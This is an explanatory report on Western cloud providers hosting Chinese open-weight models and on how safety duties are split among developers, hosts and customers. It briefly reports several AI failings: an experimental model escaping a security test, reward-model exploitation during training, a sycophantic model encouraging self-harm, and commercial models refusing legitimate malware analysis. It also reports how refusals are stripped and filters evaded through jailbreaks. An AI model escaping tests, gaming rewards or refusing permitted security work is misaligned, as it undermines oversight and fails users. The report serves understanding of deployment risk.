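# Chinese open-weight models on Western clouds: who is responsible for their safety

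## What it means to host a Chinese open-weight model

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM), publish AI models that anyone may download. Western cloud companies run these models on computers they control and sell access to them. Their customers can build products on a Chinese model without dealing with the company that trained it.

When a company keeps its model's weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the same company trains and tests the model, decides what it should refuse and cuts off customers who abuse it. Hosting an open-weight model splits this work between the developer, which doesn't see the model in use on someone else's servers, and the cloud provider, which had no part in training it. What each can do about safety depends on how the model is stored and run.

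### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, the developer feeds enormous amounts of text through the program and keeps adjusting the numbers until the output is good. Everything the model learns is stored in those numbers, including French grammar and the tendency to refuse to help with nerve gas. Anyone who has the file therefore has the model, and can keep using it even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, as the news agency IANS noted in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

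An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but the formal definition is stricter. Lim and Wen (2026), in *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*, reserve "open source" for releases that also include the code and the training data. Very few releases meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of training data that the formal definition requires. A host can therefore test how the finished model behaves, but it has no good way of finding out what the model was trained on.

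Running the model (inference) means loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips (GPUs) and doing a long calculation for every token (a word or a piece of one). DeepSeek-R1, the model that started the Western rush in early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and AWS News Feed (2025) lists a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips as suitable for it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to its model card. The chip maker AMD, which got K3 working on eight of its MI355X chips, puts the model's file at about 1.56 terabytes. That is roughly four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot must be storing the numbers in a coarsely rounded form.

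K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", a network containing 896 sub-networks, of which a selection step picks sixteen for each token. This greatly reduces calculation but saves hardly any memory, because all the weights must stay loaded in case the next token needs them. Some models also come in smaller versions (DeepSeek released V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters and also, for cheaper work, with 284 billion, by NVIDIA's count), but the strongest models need machines that most businesses neither own nor want to maintain. A host buys or rents these machines and spreads their cost over many customers.

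The software, by contrast, is free, and so are the instructions. vLLM, a widely used open program for running models, has a serving guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, that covers two releases of the model, one from September 2026 and an update from October. The releases differ only in their weights, and an operator switches between them by changing a name in a command. The guide recommends staying on the September release to reproduce earlier results. If DeepSeek corrects a fault in its model, the correction doesn't reach a hosted copy until the host switches to the new weights.

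### Four parties

Airbnb's customer support involves four parties. Alibaba, the developer, trained Qwen and published its weights. The host is a US-based service provider, which supplies the infrastructure according to passages of a congressional report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb, the customer, adapts the model and builds an assistant on it. The end users are the travellers and property owners who take their complaints to the assistant, and they may not know that Alibaba is involved.

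Each party mostly deals with its neighbour. The traveller accepts Airbnb's terms, and Airbnb has its arrangement with the provider. Nobody in the chain needs to deal with Alibaba beyond the licence that comes with the file. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in May 2026 that Airbnb is not a customer of Alibaba and gives no Chinese company any data (Bloomberg, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). There are exceptions, and they may become more common. Moonshot requires companies that serve Kimi K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it (Bresnick, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026).

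One company can also fill several of these roles. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. Like Moonshot, it is a developer, and it also sells the result under its own name. The public learned of Composer 2's origin only because an independent programmer recognised the base model, IANS reported. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China investigated Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash during 2026. They consider such models hard to trace mainly because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

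### Three routes to the same model

Someone who wants to use a DeepSeek model can use DeepSeek's own service, use a Western host, or download the weights and run the model on their own computers. The model may be identical in all three cases, but the request goes to a different party's computers in each.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can see the requests | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|---|
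| The developer's first-party service | The developer | The developer, and any customer whose product sits in between | The same |
| A Western host | The host | The host and the customer | The host and the customer |
| One's own machines | The customer | The customer | The customer |

A question sent to DeepSeek's own service goes to servers that DeepSeek controls, so the company can read it, filter it, keep it or close the user's account. A question to the same model on Amazon's Bedrock service goes to one of Amazon's data centres instead. AWS told customers in its March 2025 announcement, *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, that it shares neither their inputs nor the model's outputs with any model provider. DeepSeek therefore cannot see or stop a dangerous request on Bedrock. The House committees, which are critical of these models, accept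 that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Their main remaining worry is that American firms will come to depend on Chinese models, as small phone carriers once did on Huawei's equipment, and find them slow and costly to replace. Another is that whatever the developer trained into the weights stays there wherever the model runs.

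"Can see" in the table refers only to access. A host may well promise its customers not to read or store what they send, and the more faithfully it keeps that promise, the less it will notice.

When a customer runs a model on its own machines, no outside party is involved, and the machines don't even need an outside connection. IANS reported that the committees found, in Chinese military procurement records, a project that called for running models from four Chinese labs on an isolated network. Other arrangements fall between this and a fully managed service. Amazon, for example, offers R1 as a managed service, as a model that customers run on infrastructure they manage, and as a model they can modify elsewhere and import. The more of the operation a customer takes over, the more responsible it becomes for blocking harmful content, whether or not it realizes this.

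The power to block a model's use can also hinder legitimate security work. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face, the site where developers publish most open weights. Hugging Face first tried commercial American models to help it examine the attack, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

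### Three layers of protection

*Model-level safeguards* are protections that the developer trains into the weights, mainly learned refusals. Every copy of the model therefore includes them, wherever it runs, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them. The US standards institute NIST assessed Zhipu's newest model as the strongest open-weight model yet at hacking, and the House committees estimate that someone could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

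*System-level safeguards* are the protections an operator puts around a model, such as filters that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, or limits on which files and programs an AI agent may touch. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a host that downloads a model doesn't get the filters the developer runs on its own app, however good they are. The host has to build or buy its own, or go without. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face whom Hall interviewed, thinks safety increasingly depends on this surrounding system, particularly on an agent's permissions and whether it works in an isolated environment.

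*Abuse monitoring* means looking for misuse across a customer's requests over time, with the power to warn or suspend the customer. A filter judges one message at a time, and some misuse looks harmless that way. For example, US federal investigators have described Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. Each question might have come from a student, and only someone who could compare accounts would see the pattern. Monitoring requires records, staff and access to the traffic, and like the filters, it doesn't come with the weights.

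When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody else can monitor how they use it. According to public reports that the House Committee on Homeland Security cites, an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. A host had a chance to notice this use of the model only if the attacker reached it through that host instead of running it privately.

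### From January 2025 to late 2026

Western clouds were quick to offer DeepSeek's models. On 29 January 2025, Microsoft promised a content filter that was on by default and that customers could opt out of (*DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025). AWS followed a day later, and Google Cloud made R1 available for experiments on its Vertex service, according to The Stack's *DeepSeek R1 is now on AWS*. AWS added a fully managed version on 10 March, by which time thousands of its customers had deployed R1 models. A revised R1 reached Azure in June, where deployments grew fourfold in under 36 hours compared with the original, according to Moneypenny's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (2025). AWS added DeepSeek-V3.1 to Bedrock on 18 September.

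By then the interest had spread from the clouds to their customers. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, drew attention by saying that the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for its support chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", The Wire China (2025) reported. DeepSeek's V4 came out in April 2026, followed in July by Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American systems on several benchmarks. That month Fortune (2026) wrote that the start-up Lindy had reportedly dropped Anthropic's tools for DeepSeek V4 and that Siemens was experimenting with Chinese models for its daily operations.

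Two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about Chinese AI on 29 April and extended the inquiry to DoorDash on 31 July. Jones (2026) first reported the April letters in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The committees published their report on 20 November 2026. One of its twelve recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work.

### How many hosts, how much use

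Bresnick found that in November 2026 at least sixteen inference providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, offered DeepSeek's latest model. Inference providers are companies whose main business is running other people's models. Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, for example, are American companies that serve Chinese models on American chips. Each host may filter the same model differently or not at all, and if one host suspends a customer, that customer can apply to the others.

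Figures on use are harder to come by, and the best public ones are from OpenRouter, a routing service that passes each request on to one of several hosts. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most-used models by token volume in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The lead has since grown. In the last full week of November, the seven Chinese models in the top ten handled about 166 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens, or 66%, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*. One DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion of those. A year earlier, the whole platform handled about six trillion tokens in a week.

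Those numbers leave out the developers' own services, the big clouds, private installations and consumer apps, so they are a poor guide to the world market. They also measure tokens rather than spending. In spending on coding, one of the platform's larger categories, non-Chinese models held seven of the top ten places. OpenRouter's ranking is based on who built each model, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic went to Western hosts and how much to the developers themselves.

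For the third route, the only figures are download counts. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, according to the site's spring 2026 report, as cited by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Nobody tracks whether a downloaded model ends up on a host's servers, in a company's data centre or on a student's laptop.

Airbnb and DoorDash, the two companies that Congress questioned most closely about daily operations, show how firms use these models. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and property owners, and a second Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, all on servers in the United States. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent $5,000 or more each in computing and operating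 costs. One of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* (Tolomia, 2026). DoorDash told the committees that it could drop most of these models almost at once, but that replacing one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so, as the committees observed, spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

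## What the Chinese lab hands over, and on what terms

A host that wants to serve DeepSeek's V4-Pro starts at the model's page on Hugging Face. There DeepSeek provides dozens of weight files, most of them 13.9 gigabytes, along with three folders named "assets", "encoding" and "inference", a licence, and a model card that describes the model for prospective users. The host signs nothing, and DeepSeek may never learn that the host is distributing its model.

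### Refusals inside the weights

Any protection in the download is in the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published that September, describes how DeepSeek trained R1 to refuse. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers from a model, each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It used them to train a second model, the safety reward model, to score individual answers. R1 then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions repeatedly and training shifts its weights towards high-scoring answers. For questions from the safety set, the safety reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning that R1 writes before it answers.

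DeepSeek used these model-based scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the scorer.

A host can undo these refusals by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples), as DeepSeek warns in the paper. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a customer that adapts a model to answer questions about refunds may unintentionally make it less cautious.

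Chinese labs also cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

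### The model card and the missing safety results

DeepSeek's official documentation for V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data. DeepSeek says, for example, that it screens training text for personal information. The documentation contains no safety test results and no account of which requests the model should refuse.

The much longer research paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has no safety chapter either. Its evaluations cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents, Chinese writing, web search and office work. DeepSeek trained separate expert models and merged them into V4, and it gives mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following as examples of the experts' fields. V4 may well refuse dangerous requests reliably, but a host can't learn that from DeepSeek and has to test for itself.

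The way DeepSeek handles a chatbot's side tasks suggests where it draws the line between model and service. These tasks include deciding whether to search the web and choosing a title for the conversation, and companies usually give them to a separate small model. V4 does them itself when a special marker follows the text, so anyone who downloads the weights gets this capability too. The paper lists six kinds of side task, none of which is checking whether a request is dangerous.

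DeepSeek does advise hosts on other matters. Its card for the official V4-Pro release of August 2026, which the inference provider FriendliAI reproduces on its site as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, recommends settings for how random the model's word choices should be and a maximum output of 384,000 tokens at the higher levels of reasoning effort.

R1 is the exception, because the supplement to its paper includes a full safety report. But the report uses comparison scores that DeepSeek took from a public website in April 2025, so it must have been finished after Western clouds began serving R1 in January.

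### The filter that stays behind

The R1 report describes a "risk control system" that ran on DeepSeek's own service and isn't included in the download. After each exchange, the system compared the user's question with a list of keywords. If it found a match, it sent the question and answer, along with a fixed set of instructions, to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models. V3 judged the answer against eleven standards, and the service could then retract the exchange.

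Most of these standards would suit a host anywhere. They rule out hate speech, instructions for making weapons, help with hacking, encouragement of self-harm and invented medical advice. Others seem to reflect where DeepSeek operates, since answers must respect "local policies" and must not teach people how to get around network restrictions. A Western host would probably want to rewrite those, and could easily do so because DeepSeek published the instructions in full. But DeepSeek described the keyword list without publishing it, and a question that matches no keyword never reaches the reviewing model.

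DeepSeek then measured R1 with and without the system:

| What DeepSeek measured | R1 alone | R1 with risk control |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safety score | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek's own questions, unsafe answers | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek's own questions, refusals | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Own questions with jailbreaks, unsafe answers | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Own questions with jailbreaks, refusals | 1.9% | 87.3% |
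| Questions in 50 languages, safety score | 74.2% | 85.9% |

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests. For its own test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions in the two languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and in a sample its verdicts agreed with those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time. For the jailbreak test, the researchers combined these questions with 2,232 instructions designed to trick a model into answering.

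The jailbreak result should worry a host most, because without the filter R1 gave unsafe answers to about six of every seven jailbreak questions. DeepSeek attributes the weakness of open models to the lack of a risk control system when others run them. That can't be the whole explanation, because V3 gave unsafe answers to only 36.4% without its filter. R1 was unusually easy to trick, and its filter compensated for that.

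It did so mostly by refusing. The filtered service refused 87.3% of questions under jailbreaks and 27.3% of the ordinary set. The ordinary questions all touch on sensitive topics, so an average user would see far fewer refusals. The scoring in the 50-language test also favors filters, because a refusal earned four points, compared with five for a safe answer and none for an unsafe one.

The HarmBench gap is probably less alarming than it looks. DeepSeek found that R1 did badly on copyright, for instance by writing out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request, and a host may care less about song lyrics than about explosives. Hiding R1's reasoning raised the unfiltered score from 35.0% to 58.0%, so a host that shows customers the reasoning passes on more harmful text than one that shows only the answer.

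DeepSeek also writes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour. The figures support this only for the filtered service, where 6.6% of answers in that category were unsafe. The bare model's rate was 28.9%, its second worst of four categories. Overall, DeepSeek is more careful, rating the bare model's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o from May 2024, and the filtered service's as superior. The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run, so it is fairer to compare them with DeepSeek's filtered service. A host that adds no filters is offering something closer to the bare model.

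DeepSeek recommends that developers who deploy R1 as a service build a risk control system similar to its own and adapt the standards to their needs. It gives the same advice to anyone who builds a service on open models. Its V4 documentation doesn't repeat this advice.

### Accounts and rules of use

The filter works alongside rules that bind only DeepSeek's own users. DeepSeek's terms of use (2026) let it review how people use the service. They ban, among other things, content that incites violence, exploits minors or gives instructions for a crime. DeepSeek can warn users, suspend or close their accounts, and stop them from registering again. If it suspects a crime, it keeps the records and reports the matter to the authorities.

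Under its platform terms of January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) makes companies that build products on its programming interface responsible for managing their end users' behaviour. These companies must also set up monitoring, warnings and emergency procedures against misuse.

None of this applies to a Western host. In the V4 documentation, the "Acceptable Use Policy" row points to the platform terms for the interface and to the MIT licence for the downloaded weights. The MIT licence contains no rules on acceptable use. Oddly, DeepSeek therefore requires a company to have a monitoring system if it builds on DeepSeek's own servers, where DeepSeek can already watch for abuse, but not if it runs the same model in Virginia.

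### Alibaba's optional filters

Alibaba offers hosts more help by publishing Qwen3Guard alongside its Qwen models. Qwen3Guard is a family of small models that classify text as safe, unsafe or controversial. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares such filters, lists versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 1.19 million training examples. The smallest would add very little cost for a host that already runs a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

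Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. The "Gen" version reads a question, or a question with its answer, and writes out a verdict. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical AI models, uses it as a judge. The "Stream" version checks an answer while the main model is still producing it, so a host can stop the answer partway. DeepSeek's system for R1 checked an exchange only after it was complete.

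The host has to decide whether Qwen3Guard should treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the largest Gen model an average F1 score of 90.0 for recognising harmful English prompts, where 100 would mean that it caught every harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. But that average uses whichever mode did better on each of the seven benchmarks, and a host must choose a mode before it knows what its customers will ask. In strict mode throughout, the same model averages about 86 and scores below 70 on two of the benchmarks.

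*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another filter, reports similar results from a comparison of several models across languages. The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, while the smallest averaged 82.6 and 79.9. Changing the largest model's mode therefore made more difference than a thirteenfold increase in size. In loose mode, the largest scored slightly higher than Google's ShieldGemma, at 86.0, and far higher than Meta's Llama Guard 4, at 63.3. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing approach, tests Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so a host reading that comparison should check which mode it would use itself.

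According to *TRACE*, Qwen3Guard doesn't explain its verdicts or accept a host's own risk categories, while a filter built on OpenAI's gpt-oss does both. A host with its own rules may therefore be better off with written instructions like DeepSeek's, which it can edit line by line.

Qwen3Guard is a separate download that classifies text from any source, so it would work just as well with DeepSeek or Kimi. Casper and colleagues see value in labs releasing filters with their weights, but note that anyone running the model can easily turn them off. On a hosted service, only the host can do this, because customers never hold the weights.

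### What the licences require of a host

The licences for DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models do not require a host to keep any safeguard. V4 is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as copies include the copyright notice and the text of the licence. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which adds a patent licence and requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark the changes. Both licences disclaim warranties and liability, and neither has terms on refusals, filters, testing or misuse.

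Even the duties in these licences barely affect a host, because they apply when someone passes on copies of the model, and a host sells answers while keeping the weights on its own machines. A host could remove V4's refusals and sell access to the modified model without breaching DeepSeek's licence, although it might well break a law or its own promises.

Any rules that bind the customer therefore come from the host. On its trial service page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, NVIDIA applies its own trial terms and model agreement and mentions the MIT licence as additional information. It also notes that it neither owns nor developed the model.

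Moonshot has moved furthest from this pattern, though for commercial reasons. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was the MIT text plus a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. When the K3 weights appeared on 27 July 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that their licence was no longer described as a modified MIT licence. The K3 licence requires many hosts to make a deal with Moonshot.

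In that licence, Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to a model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that does this must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to AI. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and expects it to catch almost every cloud that resells models. The definition excludes products that merely contain K3 as a feature. It also excludes services that only relay requests to other hosts, which would seem to exempt a routing service such as OpenRouter.

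Customers can avoid this by using K3 through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners". The licence doesn't specify how a partner becomes certified.

On safety, the published text requires only that the licensee obey applicable laws. A host that broke a law requiring it to filter would also breach the licence, but the clause creates no new duty. Moonshot also disclaims liability for the model and its outputs.

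### What a separate agreement could contain

Moonshot could nonetheless put safety terms into its agreements with hosts, and it has more power to do so than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's MIT licence gives permission to everyone at once, so DeepSeek has no later chance to set conditions. Moonshot deals with each large host individually before the host may earn anything from K3. It could require the host to leave the trained refusals intact, run a filter, look for abuse, report serious cases, and replace faulty weights with a corrected version within a set number of days. Because the definition covers fine-tuning, Moonshot could also limit how far the host's customers may retrain the model. It could make partners pass a safety test to get their certificate.

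The clause doesn't cover small hosts or companies that run K3 for internal use, and a contract is unlikely to deter someone who misuses K3 on private machines. Moonshot also has an incentive to keep the agreement easy to sign, because a host that found the terms too demanding could offer DeepSeek's V4 instead, and Moonshot would lose the income.

The largest such negotiation became public in August 2026. Reuters reported, according to Outlook Business, that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 services. It had reportedly offered other big customers similar terms. No Chinese AI developer had previously made such a deal with the biggest US cloud companies, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. Moonshot needs the big clouds because few customers can afford to run K3 themselves.

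The talks were at an early stage and might not have produced a deal. It is unclear whether any of the three clouds has since signed one. Smaller providers had already agreed to share revenue, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International disclosed such a deal in July without publishing its terms. When Moonshot released the weights that month, Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

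None of these deals has a publicly known safety term. The open questions in the talks with the big clouds were how to divide revenue, how to audit token use and, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, how Moonshot would get access to data. The reports don't specify which data. Token counts would be enough for billing, but to look for abuse itself, Moonshot would need to see what customers ask. Many customers choose an American host so that no Chinese company can see that. A safety term that respected that choice would have to make the host monitor use and send Moonshot at most a summary.

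A contract also carries a political risk. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Officials accused the company of using Anthropic's technology and illegally acquired Nvidia chips to build K3, which Moonshot denies. Interconnected argues that Washington could more easily block a signed agreement than the use of files anyone can download. If it did, a large host would lose both its right to sell K3 and any safety terms in the agreement.

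## How Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock serve these models

Microsoft sells access to Chinese models through Foundry, the AI service of its Azure cloud, and Amazon does so through Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). In both, the customer's software sends requests over the internet to a model that the cloud company usually runs on its own machines. The customer usually pays by the token.

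Suppose a small company builds a programming assistant on a DeepSeek model, and a user asks it for a program that collects saved passwords from other people's computers. If the company had bought access from DeepSeek, DeepSeek could retract the answer and close the account. On a Western cloud, the outcome depends on which safety settings the cloud company turns on by default and how the small company changes them.

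| Step | Azure, for a model Microsoft sells itself | Bedrock, for a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | An Azure account; no extra registration for DeepSeek or Kimi | An AWS account and a key |
| Filter on the question | On by default; the customer can switch it off | None until the customer sets one up |
| The model | Refuses or answers as its developer trained it | The same |
| Filter on the answer | On by default; the customer can switch it off | None until the customer sets one up |
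| Records | The model itself keeps none | Off by default; only the customer can turn them on or read them |
| Sanctions | The customer must follow Microsoft's rules of use | AWS may demand an explanation and suspend the customer |

### The request on Azure

Microsoft first checks that the request comes from a customer. The assistant's software identifies itself with a secret key or through Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system. Either way, Microsoft learns which company sent the question about passwords, but only that company can know which user typed it. On a May 2026 list of the models it sells itself, Microsoft required customers to register before using xAI's Grok 4 or an OpenAI model that can operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, but not before using DeepSeek or Kimi.

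Microsoft's filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, then checks the question. In its catalogue overview for the older "classic" version of Foundry, Microsoft says the filter is on by default for language models in "serverless" deployments, where Microsoft runs the machines and the customer sends requests. Microsoft says the default filter detects hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.

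A request for a password stealer doesn't clearly fit any of Content Safety's four categories, so it may well get through. Content Safety can also check for jailbreak attempts, but the user in this example hasn't tried one. DeepSeek's filter for its own R1 service had a rule against helping with hacking, although it applied only when a question matched DeepSeek's keyword list. A company that moves from DeepSeek's service to Azure gains a filter that Microsoft maintains, but it may lose the hacking rule, which is the most important one for a programming assistant.

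The customer can also switch the filter off with a toggle, either when it first sets up the model or at any time afterwards, and Microsoft doesn't mention any need for permission. The customer has a financial reason to do so, since Microsoft may charge separately for filtering.

A customer can also lose the filter without turning it off. In the classic version of Foundry, the default filter works only with the Model Inference API, one of the programming interfaces Microsoft offers for reaching the same model. Customers who use another interface get no filtering unless they add it. The same is true of "managed compute", where customers rent whole machines with the model loaded on them and pay by the hour, though they can connect Content Safety themselves.

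If the question gets past the filter, only the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the weights can prevent an answer. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 showed that these refusals are not very reliable for this sort of request. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals, deliberately or by accident, if Microsoft lets them fine-tune it. Qwen-32B was the only Chinese model on Microsoft's May 2026 list of models that customers could fine-tune.

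Content Safety then checks the answer against the same categories, and the same toggle controls this check. A working password stealer looks like any other code and contains nothing hateful or violent, so the filter would be less likely to catch it than an answer that explained how to hurt someone.

Microsoft describes itself as the "data processor" for serverless deployments, a privacy-law term for a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. It doesn't share questions or answers with the model's developer or use them to train any model. The models are "stateless", meaning they store nothing between requests, and Content Safety judges material in real time. A system like this can catch a bad message, but it can't detect that fifty harmless-looking messages are related. Microsoft could still look for such patterns with a separate system, since its promise about statelessness covers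 only the models.

By contract, every Foundry customer must follow the acceptable use policy in Microsoft's standard terms and a separate code of conduct for AI services. Customers must also put "appropriate measures" in place to keep their use within those rules, and Microsoft gives Content Safety as an example. In the password case, Microsoft would therefore expect the small company to have prevented the problem, and any sanction would affect the company and all of its users.

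### Which models Microsoft sells itself

How Microsoft classifies a model affects several things, including the default filter. Microsoft divides the more than 1,900 models in Foundry's catalogue into two groups. It hosts and sells a small selection itself, under the label "Direct from Azure". It says it has evaluated these models and reviewed them against its internal responsible AI standards. It also provides support and service-level agreements, which include guarantees on matters such as availability.

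All the other models come from "partners and community". According to the overview, their providers typically validate, support and maintain them. Microsoft calls them "Non-Microsoft Products" on the page that lists them, a term from its standard contract.

DeepSeek's main models are in the first group. By May 2026 Microsoft was selling six of them, from the original R1 to V3.2, along with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All except the original R1 were "previews", a label Microsoft uses for models that aren't yet on a normal release schedule. It has since added DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Kimi-K2.6 to the catalogue under the same "Direct from Azure" label. A Microsoft price list also includes Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.7 Code among the models the company hosts and manages.

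The second group includes Fireworks on Foundry, a service in which the inference provider Fireworks AI runs open models on its own systems and Microsoft offers them inside Foundry. The first four models Microsoft announced were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and M2.5 from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Fireworks AI now advertises more than twenty, including GLM models from Zhipu.

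| Developer | Microsoft sells it directly | Available through Fireworks on Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, R1-0528, V3-0324, V3.1, V3.2, V3.2-Speciale, V4-Pro, V4-Flash | V3.2, V4-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6, K2.7 Code | Kimi K2.5, K3 |
| MiniMax | None on the May 2026 list | M2.5 |
| Zhipu | None on the May 2026 list | GLM models |

Microsoft Foundry's catalogue lists DeepSeek V4-Pro twice, under names that differ only by the prefix "FW", but the terms are quite different. On the *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* listing, Microsoft warns that it will share data with Fireworks, that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems, and that Foundry's promises about where data stays don't apply. A company that chose Azure because it trusted Microsoft with its data would need to notice this difference. It gets some notice, because Microsoft requires customers to enable Fireworks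 for their whole account first, on a page that sets out the terms.

Fireworks describes the same service as "first-party in Microsoft Foundry", which is hard to reconcile with "Non-Microsoft Product". Fireworks seems to be referring to the platform around the model, since customers sign in, pay and set their internal controls through Microsoft. But Fireworks runs the model, which matters more for safety.

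Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became available on Azure through Fireworks at the end of July 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Reports in August described talks between Moonshot and Microsoft about sharing revenue. Microsoft may not have needed its own agreement to list K3, because Fireworks runs the model and K3's licence exempts services that only relay requests.

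Azure's two groups of models indicate which company a customer should contact when something breaks, not whether a model is Chinese or Western, risky or safe. Anthropic's Claude models are Non-Microsoft Products, although Anthropic tests and monitors them far more closely than DeepSeek does its open models. Customers who use Claude on Azure accept Anthropic's commercial terms, whereas customers who use DeepSeek on Azure deal with Microsoft.

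It is not entirely clear which terms cover the DeepSeek models that Microsoft sells itself. In the same overview, Microsoft also writes that models from any provider other than Microsoft are Non-Microsoft Products, covered by the terms supplied with them. Read literally, that includes these DeepSeek models. But on the page that lists the partner models, Microsoft applies the term only to models it does not sell directly, which seems to be the intended meaning.

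### What Microsoft tells customers about R1

Microsoft added R1 to its model catalogue in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published the weights. It said the model had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means having testers attack a system to find its faults. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog* also mentions automated tests of the model's behaviour and extensive security reviews, but gives no results.

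Microsoft gave customers more information in its model card for the revised R1 of May 2025, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*. In it, Microsoft says its own staff and outside researchers found R1 to be "less aligned than other models", meaning it had undergone less of the refinement that makes a model's behaviour safe and appropriate. As a result, Microsoft says, R1 is more likely to produce harmful content and scores lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

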